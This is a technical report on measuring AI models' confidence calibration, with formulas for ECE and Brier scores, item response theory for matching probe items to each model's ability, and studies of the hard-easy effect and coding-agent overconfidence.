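# Using item response theory to match calibration test items to each AI model's ability

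## How confidence, ability and item difficulty are measured

A calibration probe tests how well an AI model can predict its own success. The model gives a confidence and attempts a question or task, called a probe item, and the tester compares the confidence with the outcome. The result depends heavily on how hard the items are for that model. A benchmark's "hard" label is not enough to determine this, because an item that one model fails may be easy for another. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, places test-takers and items on one numerical scale, so a tester can estimate which items a given model will probably pass, probably fail, or pass about half the time.

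*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed attempt to fix an error in an authentication service. Before any code was written, an agent that had looked at the problem estimated a 72% chance of success. Another agent, checking the work in progress, estimated 78%. A reviewer of the finished patch estimated 92%, and a reviewer instructed to look for bugs still estimated 85%.

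That failure alone does not show that 72% was wrong, because an agent that succeeds on 72 of every 100 such jobs still fails on 28. Checking whether an agent's estimates are accurate requires results from many items. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of multi-file software repairs. Reviewing agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex gave the patches an average 73% chance of working, but 35% of them worked.

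It also matters whether the tester asks for a model's confidence before or after the attempt. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured models' confidence on 1,140 short Python tasks before the models attempted them. They set the reasoning budget to zero because a model that reasons before it answers can solve a short task in its hidden reasoning, and its stated confidence is then no longer a prediction. Kaddour and colleagues addressed the same problem by letting the forecasting agent read the repository but not run or change code.

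For long tasks, evaluators must also choose what counts as the outcome. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) scores confidence against the success of the whole episode rather than the current step, because many routes can lead to the goal and "correct" has no clear meaning for a single step. It counts a missing or garbled confidence as 0.5, and the averages below include each of these defaults as if it were the model's own output.

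### Four measures of confidence

For each item i of N, cᵢ is the model's stated confidence, a number between 0 and 1, and yᵢ is the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Confidence calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate. A calibrated model passes 70% of the items on which its stated confidence is 0.7.

To draw a calibration curve, or reliability diagram, the tester sorts the items into bins by stated confidence and plots each bin's success rate against its mean confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. Testers often use ten bins of equal width, but some bins may hold so few items that their success rates are mostly noise. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this by ranking the items by confidence and dividing the ranking into groups of about equal size. Equal-width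 bins work especially badly for a model like Gemini 3 Pro, whose advance estimates in the SWE-bench Pro experiment averaged 99%, because nearly all the items land in the top bin.

The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

gap = (1/N) Σ cᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

The gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence on average. Calculating it requires no bins, and Barkan and colleagues found it positive for every model they tried on the Python tasks. However, errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose an agent states 0.9 confidence on each of 40 tasks and succeeds on 28 (0.7), then states 0.3 on each of another 60 and succeeds on 24 (0.4). Its mean confidence is 0.54 and its accuracy is 0.52. The gap of +0.02 suggests good calibration, although the agent was overconfident by 0.2 on the first set and underconfident by 0.1 on the second.

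Expected calibration error (ECE) stops the cancelling by taking the size of the error in each bin before averaging. With nₖ items in bin k, success rate accₖ and mean confidence confₖ,

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |accₖ − confₖ|

For the agent above, this is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14. ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of the gap, because the gap is the same weighted sum without the absolute value taken in each bin. The two are equal when confidence is too high in every bin or too low in every bin, so a difference between them shows that it is too high in some bins and too low in others. Kaddour and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.5 judged work that was three-quarters done, its mean confidence was 0.17 and its success rate was 0.27, a gap of −0.10, but its ECE was 0.21.

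ECE changes with the number and boundaries of the bins. It can also be low when a model's confidence is uninformative. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that where accuracy is high, a model that gives the same high confidence to everything will look good. The agent above could have brought its ECE to exactly zero by reporting 0.52 on all 100 tasks, but its confidence would not have shown which tasks it was likely to fail. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) found that a curve that pools several kinds of item can be near the diagonal even when the curves for the separate kinds are not.

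The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. The case for it rests on a short piece of algebra. Say the model's true chance on an item is p and it states c. With probability p it succeeds and scores (1 − c)², and with probability 1 − p it fails and scores c². The expected score is

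p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The last term is zero only when c = p, so stating p gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. If p is 0.3, a stated confidence of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21, while 0.8 has an expected score of 0.46. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Hathidara uses the same identity, with the sign reversed, to reward agents for honest confidence during training.

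A model that can only choose its stated confidence cannot change the other term, p(1 − p). This term is 0.25 on an item with a 50% chance of success and 0.09 on an item with a 10% or 90% chance. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a Brier score of 0 as perfect calibration, which is slightly imprecise. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.25 if every item has a 50% chance of success, and a model scores 0 only if it is certain and right every time.

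Unlike ECE, the Brier score rewards telling likely successes from likely failures, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) also points out. The agent with 100 tasks has a Brier score of 0.25, practically the same as if it had said 0.52 for every task. If it had sorted the tasks the same way but said 0.7 instead of 0.9 and 0.4 instead of 0.3, its score would have improved to 0.228. Its poorly calibrated confidence therefore cancelled out the benefit of sorting the tasks.

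The table compares the measures for the advance estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected. Its last column gives the calculated Brier score of a forecaster who predicts the model's overall success rate on every task.

| Model | Success rate | Mean confidence | Signed gap | ECE | Brier | Brier, success rate repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.35 | 0.70 | +0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
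| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.22 | 0.99 | +0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.64 | +0.37 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

All three models do worse than the dull forecaster. The comparison is somewhat unfair because nobody had told the models their success rates. Each model also had only 100 tasks, and Gemini succeeded on just 22, so the second decimal place means little. Still, the shortfall is too large for these limitations to explain easily.

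### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A success rate of 35% depends on both the model and the tasks. Easier tasks would have raised it and changed the gap, the ECE and the Brier score, even if the model had stated its confidence in the same way. Test designers faced a version of this problem long ago. Lord (1951), in *A Theory of Test Scores and Their Relation to the Trait Measured*, started from the observation that the peculiarities of a test's items can sharply affect the distribution of scores that people interpret as measures of the examinees.

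According to the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME, 2025), item response theory (IRT) models the relation between a trait that can't be observed directly, usually an examinee's ability, and the probability of a correct response to a particular item. Sijtsma and Junker's *Item Response Theory* (2006) traces the idea to Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 made the probability that a person prefers one thing to another depend on the distance between the two on a scale. Frederic Lord's 1952 model replaced the two things with a person and a test item. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published a simpler version in 1960, and in 1968 Allan Birnbaum supplied the logistic formulas that most testers now use.

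"Calibration" and "discrimination" each have two meanings in this literature. In psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing, "calibration" means estimating an item's difficulty from the responses to it, and AI researchers have adopted this usage. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), for example, refers to calibrating items and to a calibration set of models, and neither term concerns confidence. From here on, this report uses "calibration" only for confidence and calls the estimation of an item's parameters "item fitting". Kaddour and colleagues use "discrimination" for how well a model distinguishes its successes from its failures. In IRT it is a property of an item, which is the only sense used below.

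Rasch's model has one parameter for the test-taker, ability (θ), and one for the item, difficulty (b). The success probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

or, rearranged,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b

The left-hand side is the logit of p, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Ability and difficulty are also measured in logits. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 0.50 chance of success. Its chance is 0.73 if its ability is one logit above the difficulty, 0.88 if it is two logits above, and 0.27 if it is one logit below. The zero of the scale is a convention because the formula uses only the difference between θ and b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction. Testers usually set zero at the average ability of the group that supplied the responses, and often use the group's standard deviation as the unit. Interpreting an ability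 of 1.0 therefore requires knowing which group of models set the scale.

The two-parameter model lets items differ in discrimination (a), which is how steeply the chance of success on an item rises with ability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The chance of success is still one half at θ = b, where the curve is steepest, with a slope of a/4. Moving one unit up the ability scale now raises the logit of success by a. The Iowa Reading Research Center (2020) illustrates this with three items whose discriminations are 2.5, 1.5 and 0.6 and whose difficulties are −1, 1 and 2. A test-taker whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty passes it with probability 0.92 if a = 2.5, but only 0.65 if a = 0.6.

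How these same items rank in difficulty depends on the test-taker's ability. The item at b = 2 has the highest b of the set, but a weak test-taker with θ = −1 has a 0.14 chance of passing it, compared with 0.05 for the steeper item at b = 1. The two curves cross near θ = 0.33, and below that point the item with the higher b is the easier of the two. Rasch's model prevents such crossings by giving every item the same slope.

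Real items usually differ in slope. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted IRT models to 192 language models' responses to eight safety benchmarks, treating the behaviour each benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request, as a correct answer. Within each benchmark, discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) also chose the two-parameter model, for six general benchmarks. They found that many items with low discrimination were mislabelled, which makes sense because greater ability does little to help a model match a wrong answer key.

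The three-parameter model adds a floor for guessing. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing still has about one chance in four. Psychometricians often write the floor as c, but c already stands for confidence, so let it be g:

p = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The textbook *The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory* (2022) builds the formula from two mutually exclusive cases. The test-taker either succeeds with the probability given by the two-parameter model, or fails that way and then succeeds with probability g, the floor. At θ = b, the overall probability of success is (1 + g)/2, which is 0.625 for four options with g = 0.25. The curve is also flatter than the two-parameter curve, with a steepest slope of a(1 − g)/4.

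Whether language models need the extra parameter depends on the items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that it improved the fit on one of eight safety benchmarks by one standard criterion and on none by a stricter one. But they scored free-form replies, with no listed options, so their result is weak evidence about multiple-choice tests. A coding task checked by a hidden test suite should have a floor close to zero. It may instead have a ceiling, because even a very able agent will sometimes fail if the suite is faulty or the environment occasionally crashes. A four-parameter model allows for such a ceiling, but it didn't improve the fit on any of the eight benchmarks.

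### What the models assume

All three formulas use a single number, θ, for ability. They therefore assume one dimension, meaning that θ captures whatever the items have in common and that two models with the same θ have the same chance of answering any given item correctly. This assumption is plausible for a set of similar tasks but doubtful for a mixture of law, chemistry and debugging. Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate scale to each benchmark after a single scale across all six gave worse results. Violating the assumption does the most harm when testers compare models with one another.

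The item response models also assume that success never becomes less likely as ability rises. Sijtsma and Junker report that curves estimated from real data mostly fit this assumption, though small local dips are quite common.

Local independence is the assumption a tester can most easily break by accident. It means that once θ is known, the outcome on one item gives no further information about the outcome on another. The probability of a set of results is then the product of the probabilities for the separate items. Sijtsma and Junker note that the assumption fails with people when examinees learn during the test, when several questions refer to the same short story, or when some items call for special knowledge that θ leaves out. Similarly, two repair tasks for AI agents may depend on the same obscure library, so that an agent familiar with it passes both.

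A tester can prevent learning during the test by starting each item in a fresh session. In one experiment, Barkan and colleagues instead offered models nine coding contracts in a row and left earlier submissions and results in view, to see whether experience would correct the models' confidence. That design is sensible for studying learning, but it would be a poor source of responses for item fitting, because success on the ninth contract could depend on what had happened in the first eight.

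### Choosing an item for a target probability

Suppose a fitted item has discrimination a = 1.5, difficulty b = 1.0 and no guessing floor, and three models have abilities θ of −0.5, 1.0 and 2.5. The differences θ − b are −1.5, 0 and 1.5. Multiplying them by a gives logits of −2.25, 0 and 2.25, which correspond to success probabilities of about 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. The same item is therefore hard for the weakest model, middling for the second and easy for the strongest. If each model reports 70% confidence, the weakest is far too confident, the second is somewhat too confident, and the strongest is not confident enough. A tester who saw only the pooled results might mistake this pattern on a single item for the hard-easy effect, which is overconfidence on hard items together with underconfidence on easy ones.

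The formula also runs backwards, and for building a probe this is the useful direction. Start from the two-parameter model in its logit form,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

Divide both sides by a and solve for b:

b = θ − (1/a) · ln(p/(1 − p))

This is the placement rule. Given a model's ability and the success probability the tester wants, it returns the difficulty to look for. At p = 0.5 the logarithm is zero and the item should sit exactly at the model's ability. Targets below one half give a negative logarithm and push the item above the model, and targets above one half pull it below. For a model with θ = 1, a ladder of five targets looks like this:

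| Target p | Logit of p | b if a = 1 | b if a = 2 | b if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 3.20 | 2.10 | 5.39 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | 1.85 | 1.42 | 2.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.58 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | −1.20 | −0.10 | −3.39 |

The difficulties needed for evenly spaced target probabilities are not evenly spaced. With a = 1, going from a target of 0.5 to 0.3 takes 0.85 of a unit of difficulty, and going from 0.3 to 0.1 takes another 1.35. A tester who picks items at equal steps of difficulty will therefore get probabilities that bunch up towards 0 and 1. The columns also show why items can't be chosen by b alone. An item at b = 2.1 gives this model a 10% chance of answering correctly if its discrimination is 2, but about 37% if its discrimination is 0.5. Since each item in a real stock has its own a and b, the practical approach is to compute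 p for every item and take those nearest the target.

These calculations treat θ as known, but in practice it is an estimate. If the estimate is 1.0 and the model's true ability is 1.5, an item chosen for even odds has a success probability of 0.62 when a = 1 and 0.73 when a = 2. Items chosen for very high or low probabilities shift less in absolute terms. For example, with a = 1, the item meant for 0.1 moves to about 0.15. Steep items are useful for measuring ability, but they miss a middling target probability by more than flatter items do when the estimate of θ is off.

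A guessing floor changes the rule. Let s be the probability that the two-parameter part of the model gives, so that p = g + (1 − g)s. Then s = (p − g)/(1 − g) and 1 − s = (1 − p)/(1 − g). The odds s/(1 − s) simplify to (p − g)/(1 − p), and the placement rule becomes

b = θ − (1/a) · ln((p − g)/(1 − p))

With g = 0, this reduces to the earlier rule. For four-option questions with g = 0.25, and again θ = 1 and a = 1, targets of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 need difficulties of about 3.64, 1.69, 0.59 and −0.87. All four are higher than before, because an item has to be harder to offset lucky guesses. A target of 0.1 is impossible because a model that guesses among four options has a 25% chance of being right, however hard the question is. In the formula, this target would require the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined.

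A tester who ignores the guessing floor will get a much easier probe than planned. The items at difficulties 3.20 and 1.85, meant for success probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, would give about 0.33 and 0.48. A model that stated 0.33 and 0.48 would be perfectly calibrated but would look overconfident if scored against the planned probabilities. To include items that a model will almost certainly fail, the tester needs questions with many more options or open-ended tasks.

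## Why the mix of difficulties changes the calibration result

A tester's choice of item difficulty can unintentionally determine whether a model looks overconfident. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on every item, however hard it is. On items it passes 90% of the time, its signed gap is 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10, so it looks underconfident by 10 points. On items it passes half the time, the gap is 0.80 − 0.50 = +0.30, so it looks overconfident by 30 points.

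If a share w of the test consists of the easier items, the overall gap is

gap = 0.80 − [0.90w + 0.50(1 − w)] = 0.30 − 0.40w

An equal mix of easy and hard items gives a gap of +0.10. Three easy items for every hard one give a gap of zero. The ECE is then also zero, because every item falls into the same confidence bin. The tester can get any gap from −0.10 to +0.30 by changing only the proportions.

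As with the agent that reported 0.52 on every task, an ECE of zero can hide a model's inability to tell easy items from hard ones. Take an equal mix of items that the model passes 95% and 65% of the time. Its success rate is 80% and its ECE is zero, but its confidence gives no hint of which kind an item is. Someone who used that confidence to decide which answers to double-check might as well pick them at random. The Brier score is 0.160 for a constant 0.80, and would be 0.1375 if the model stated 0.95 and 0.65 on the right items. (These are long-run figures. On a single test of 100 items, luck would typically move the success rate three or four points away from 80%, and the measured ECE with it.)

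### The hard-easy effect in people

Most models vary their confidence, but often by less than their success rate varies, which produces a milder version of the pattern in the constant 80% example. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found this pattern in people in 1977. In the standard experiment, participants answer general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, and state a confidence between 50% (a pure guess) and 100%. According to *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported overconfidence on items with a success rate below about 75% and underconfidence on items above it. Later reviewers described this hard-easy effect as robust and pervasive.

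Many psychologists looked for the cause in how people think. One proposal was that people search their memories for evidence that supports the answer they have already picked. Juslin and colleagues doubt that this can explain both overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, because people would have to start finding evidence against their chosen answer once the questions became easy enough.

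In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) started from two bodies of research that seemed to contradict each other. People looked underconfident when researchers grouped their judgments by the true probability of the event, but overconfident when researchers grouped them by stated confidence, as a calibration curve does. Random error in people's stated confidence can produce both results from the same data.

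Suppose a model attempts 100 items that it passes 90% of the time and 100 that it passes 50% of the time. It reports the other group's probability for a random quarter of the items in each group, and the correct probability for the rest.

| Sorted by | Group | Mean confidence | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| True probability | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
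| Stated confidence | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| Stated confidence | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

The model's mean confidence and success rate are both 0.70, so it is not overconfident on average. Sorting the items by true probability still produces a hard-easy effect, and sorting them by stated confidence makes the model look overconfident where its confidence is highest.

In this example, errors can only go down from 0.9 and up from 0.5. Juslin and colleagues call this general pattern a scale-end effect. On a scale from 50% to 100%, someone who is certain can only err downwards, and someone who is guessing can only err upwards. If people picked figures at random from this scale, their mean confidence would be 75% at every level of difficulty, so they would switch from overconfidence to underconfidence at a success rate of 75%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found the switch at about that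 rate. On the 0-to-100% scale that testers usually give language models, the corresponding point is 50%.

Another artefact can appear even when there is no error in confidence. It arises because the tester uses the observed success rate twice, first to measure difficulty and then to subtract from confidence to get the gap. Juslin and colleagues illustrate this with four invented groups whose confidence and true success rate are all 0.75. By chance, two groups have an observed success rate of 0.80 and the other two 0.70. The first two seem to have had easy items and to be underconfident by 0.05, while the other two seem to have had hard items and to be overconfident by 0.05. Calling an item hard because the model under test failed it is an extreme version of this mistake. The outcome of a failed item is 0, so any confidence above zero will count as overconfidence.

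Juslin and colleagues reviewed the studies that used two-option general-knowledge questions and concluded that controlling for these two artefacts nearly eliminates the hard-easy effect. They also found that people's results differed between questions selected by experimenters and representative samples of questions, and that difficulty alone did not explain the difference. This may apply to AI testing too, because a benchmark built from questions that earlier models got wrong is also a selected sample. Some researchers opposed the statistical account, and *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) is a critique of Erev and colleagues.

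### Telling noise from bias

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the exact condition for the effect. Compare several tests, and let u be the standard deviation of the success rate across them, v the standard deviation of mean confidence, and ρ the correlation between the two. A hard-easy effect is a negative covariance between the success rate and the gap. Because the gap is mean confidence minus the success rate, this covariance equals

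ρuv − u² = u(ρv − u)

The hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence is greater on harder tests, appears whenever ρv is smaller than u. Here u and v are the standard deviations of success rate and mean confidence across tests, and ρ is the correlation between the two. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the effect must appear if mean confidence varies less from test to test than the success rate does. Confidence that is unrelated to the questions always produces it. Judges who are perfectly calibrated on every item nearly always produce it too, because luck affects their success rates but not their confidence. Merkle concludes that researchers can't infer the cause of the effect from its presence.

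The conclusion about perfect judges depends on the simplifying assumption that Merkle's tests differ in difficulty only by chance, because of which items each one happens to contain. Chance matters much less in long tests that differ a lot in difficulty. With a true success rate of 0.7, the standard deviation of the observed rate is about 0.14 on ten items and 0.014 on 1,000.

To separate noise from bias, a tester needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the responses being scored. Otherwise, the same luck would affect both the measure of difficulty and the score. The measure could come from known probabilities, other models' responses, or a separate set of attempts by the same model.

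The tester also needs to know how large the noise is. Juslin and colleagues estimated it from their own laboratory's data and calculated how strong a hard-easy effect the ends of the scale would produce by themselves. An effect well beyond that prediction would be evidence of an additional cause. A tester could estimate a language model's noise by asking for its confidence on the same item in several wordings and measuring the spread. Repeating an identical prompt would underestimate the noise if the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output, is zero.

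The overall level of confidence is also informative. Symmetric random error on a bounded scale can pull mean confidence towards the middle of the scale, but not past it. If a model passes 20% of a set of items and its mean confidence is 80%, this kind of noise could have raised its mean confidence from 20% to 50% at most, which accounts for only 30 points of the 60-point gap.

### LifeEval: a task with known probabilities

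In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for the hard-easy effect in five reasoning models and six models they classed as chat models. They preregistered their analysis plan. Across the question sets, the models' mean confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

One set consisted of 86 logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. GPT-o3 got 97% right and GPT-4o got 36% right, but their mean confidence was similar, at 82% and 86%. GPT-o3 was therefore underconfident by 15 points and GPT-4o was overconfident by 50. Any single difficulty label for these puzzles would have been wrong for one of the two models.

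But question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which varies the difficulty of one task. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, for example an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses the age at which he will die and states the probability that its guess is within a given margin of the truth (1, 5, 10 or 20 years).

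The researchers calculated the true probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. Let qᵢ be the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age, and let Sᵢ be the chance that the person in the question lives to age i. A guess of k years with a margin of r is then correct with probability

P = Σ Sᵢ · qᵢ, summed from i = k − r to i = k + r

The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the highest P any guess could achieve. It is high when the margin is one year and the person is young, and low when the margin is 20 years and the person is 80.

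Both the difficulty and the score come from the life tables, so the luck of individual outcomes doesn't affect the comparison. The preregistered plan was instead to score each guess as right or wrong. The change seems sensible because it removes the artefact that made Juslin's four identical groups look different.

With a one-year margin, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. With a 20-year margin, their mean confidence was 80.5% and their chance of being right was 92.0%. The chance of being right rose by 82 points between the hardest level and the easiest, while confidence rose by 46.

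For each model, the researchers also regressed the gap on difficulty. If a model guesses well, a slope of 0 means its confidence falls as much as its chance of success as questions get harder, and a slope of 1 means its confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The mean slope was 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. The last column of the table gives the share of responses with strong signs that the model had used the life tables.

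| Model | Type | Mean confidence | Mean score | Slope | Signs of table use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.053 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.092 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.189 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.192 | 34.9% |
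| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.327 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.604 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.782 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.874 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.941 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.996 | 0.0% |

Apart from the smallest Llama, the models guessed about equally well, so differences in ability at the task can't explain the differences in slope. Claude Haiku 3 comes very close to the imaginary model that always reports 80%. The two types of model overlap a little, since Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to difficulty more than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

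Michael and colleagues attribute the effect largely to noise in confidence. This fits the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability, which averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. The ends of the scale probably contribute too, because 9.6% and 92.0% are both close to them. But noise doesn't explain the chat models' overall confidence. Their mean score was 52.8%, near the middle of the scale, so symmetric error should have left their mean confidence near the middle too. It was 66.5%, which suggests a bias towards overconfidence. The reasoning models had no such bias, with a mean confidence of 53.5% and a mean score of 54.2%.

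The life tables are public, and the models with the lowest slopes may have memorised them. To check, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4, itself one of the models under test, read the reasoning in every response for signs of the tables' figures. When they kept only the responses with no such signs, the mean slopes hardly changed, at 0.197 and 0.728. However, this left at most 45 responses each from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3, and GPT-o3's slope rose to 0.412. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence that a model can follow difficulty without the tables, because it had 692 responses with no signs of them and a slope of 0.177 on those responses.

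LifeEval probably makes difficulty unusually easy to notice, because the margin is written in the question, unlike in a task such as fixing a software bug. How a tester asks for confidence also matters. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that three models' confidence responded less to difficulty than people's does, and that it became more responsive when the researchers asked for confidence first and for the answer in a separate prompt. All 11 models in the LifeEval experiment date from 2024 and 2025, so their slopes may be a poor guide to those of newer models.

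### How far difficulty explains overconfident coding agents

Kaddour and colleagues tested three agents on SWE-bench Pro tasks, and none succeeded on more than 35% of them. The hard-easy effect would lead us to expect overconfidence on tasks this hard. When reviewing finished patches, Gemini 3 Pro had the largest gap between predicted and actual success. Its average predicted chance of success was 77%, but it succeeded on 22% of the tasks.

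Difficulty must account for some of that 55-point gap in an arithmetical sense. If Gemini's mean estimate stayed at 77% on easier tasks, the gap would shrink, and it would disappear if Gemini passed 77% of them. We don't know whether the estimate would stay at 77%, because Kaddour and colleagues don't break their results down by difficulty.

Noise can't explain all of Gemini's 55-point overestimate. An agent that picked its estimates at random between 0 and 100% would average 50%, which is 28 points above Gemini's success rate. The obvious explanation for the other 27 points is a bias towards optimism. The three agents' results also don't fit well with the idea that confidence follows difficulty, since the agent with the lowest success rate gave the highest mean estimate, though with three agents this could easily be chance.

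The estimates also changed a great deal while the tasks stayed the same. The gap for Claude Opus 4.5 depended on when the researchers asked:

| When the agent gave its estimate | Gap |
|---|---|
| Before the work | +0.37 |
| A quarter of the way through | +0.31 |
| Halfway through | +0.10 |
| Three-quarters of the way through | −0.10 |
| Reviewing the finished patch | +0.34 |

Difficulty can't explain the 47-point swing, because the 100 tasks were the same. The agent's confidence also fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so the drop didn't indicate which runs were going badly.

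Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agent to look for bugs, which reduced overconfidence in all three models. But GPT-5.2-Codex's mean estimate fell almost as much on patches that worked (0.11) as on patches that didn't (0.12). A uniform drop improves calibration when most patches fail. If GPT's estimates were the same on an easier set with a 73% success rate, the ordinary reviewer would be about right on average and the bug-hunting reviewer would be underconfident by about 12 points. For Gemini and Claude, the drop was larger on failed patches, which would be useful at any level of difficulty, but the evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

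Asking the same agents to estimate their chances on tasks they pass 80 or 90% of the time would be fairly easy and would settle much of this. If their mean estimates stayed near 75%, they would look underconfident on those tasks, and the main problem would be that their confidence doesn't respond to difficulty. If the estimates rose to nearly 100%, they would be overconfident on easy and hard tasks alike.

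### Confidence that barely changes

Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, asked eight models 12 short factual questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a rating of 100 for eleven answers and 95 for the other. The automatic grader marked eight of its answers correct, so its mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.33 on a 0-to-1 scale.

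But two of the four "wrong" answers were grading errors. The grader rejected "Robert B. Laughlin" because the answer key had no middle initial, and "Lord Ismay" because the key had "Hastings Ismay". Counting both as correct halves the gap to +0.16. Flash still assigned full confidence to its two real mistakes, so a rule that sent answers to a human when confidence fell below 80 would have missed both.

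Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Next 80B each repeated a single confidence figure across all 12 questions. The Claude models varied theirs more. Sonnet 4.6's confidence averaged about 92 on the answers it got right and 79 on those it got wrong. The confidence figures from Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had a standard deviation of 11 points.

Oliveira presents the probe as exploratory, and 12 questions can't establish that a model always behaves this way. On a different set of 24 questions, with a confidence scale from 1 to 10, Flash's confidence had a rank correlation of 0.55 with correctness, the highest of the eight models, although the 95% interval ran from 0.14 to 0.80. Flash's confidence may have been flat on the 12 questions partly because it could answer most of them correctly. Testing this requires questions that Flash usually gets wrong, and choosing them requires an estimate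 of how hard each question is for Flash.

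## Estimating item difficulty from a small number of models

Testers can find questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash usually gets wrong by asking it every candidate question many times, but this is expensive and has to be repeated for each new model. Item fitting uses other models' results instead. If 12 models of about Flash's ability have tried a question and nine failed, Flash will probably fail too. But a difficulty estimate based on 12 results, or even 100, is very uncertain, even if the item bank lists it to two decimal places.

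### Building the response matrix

Item fitting starts from a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Testers can fill in the matrix from published results, but these tend to cover many items and few models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million responses to more than 160,000 items, with 11 to 252 models per dataset.

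Combining results from different sources can add errors. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU because the evaluators used different test software. Batzner and colleagues also reran some public evaluations and found that the official records for one benchmark contained empty answers from the Pythia models, each scored zero. In a response matrix, an empty answer looks the same as a wrong one and makes the item seem harder than it is. For agents, each row should be a combination of model and scaffold, since performance depends on the scaffold as much as on the model, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab.

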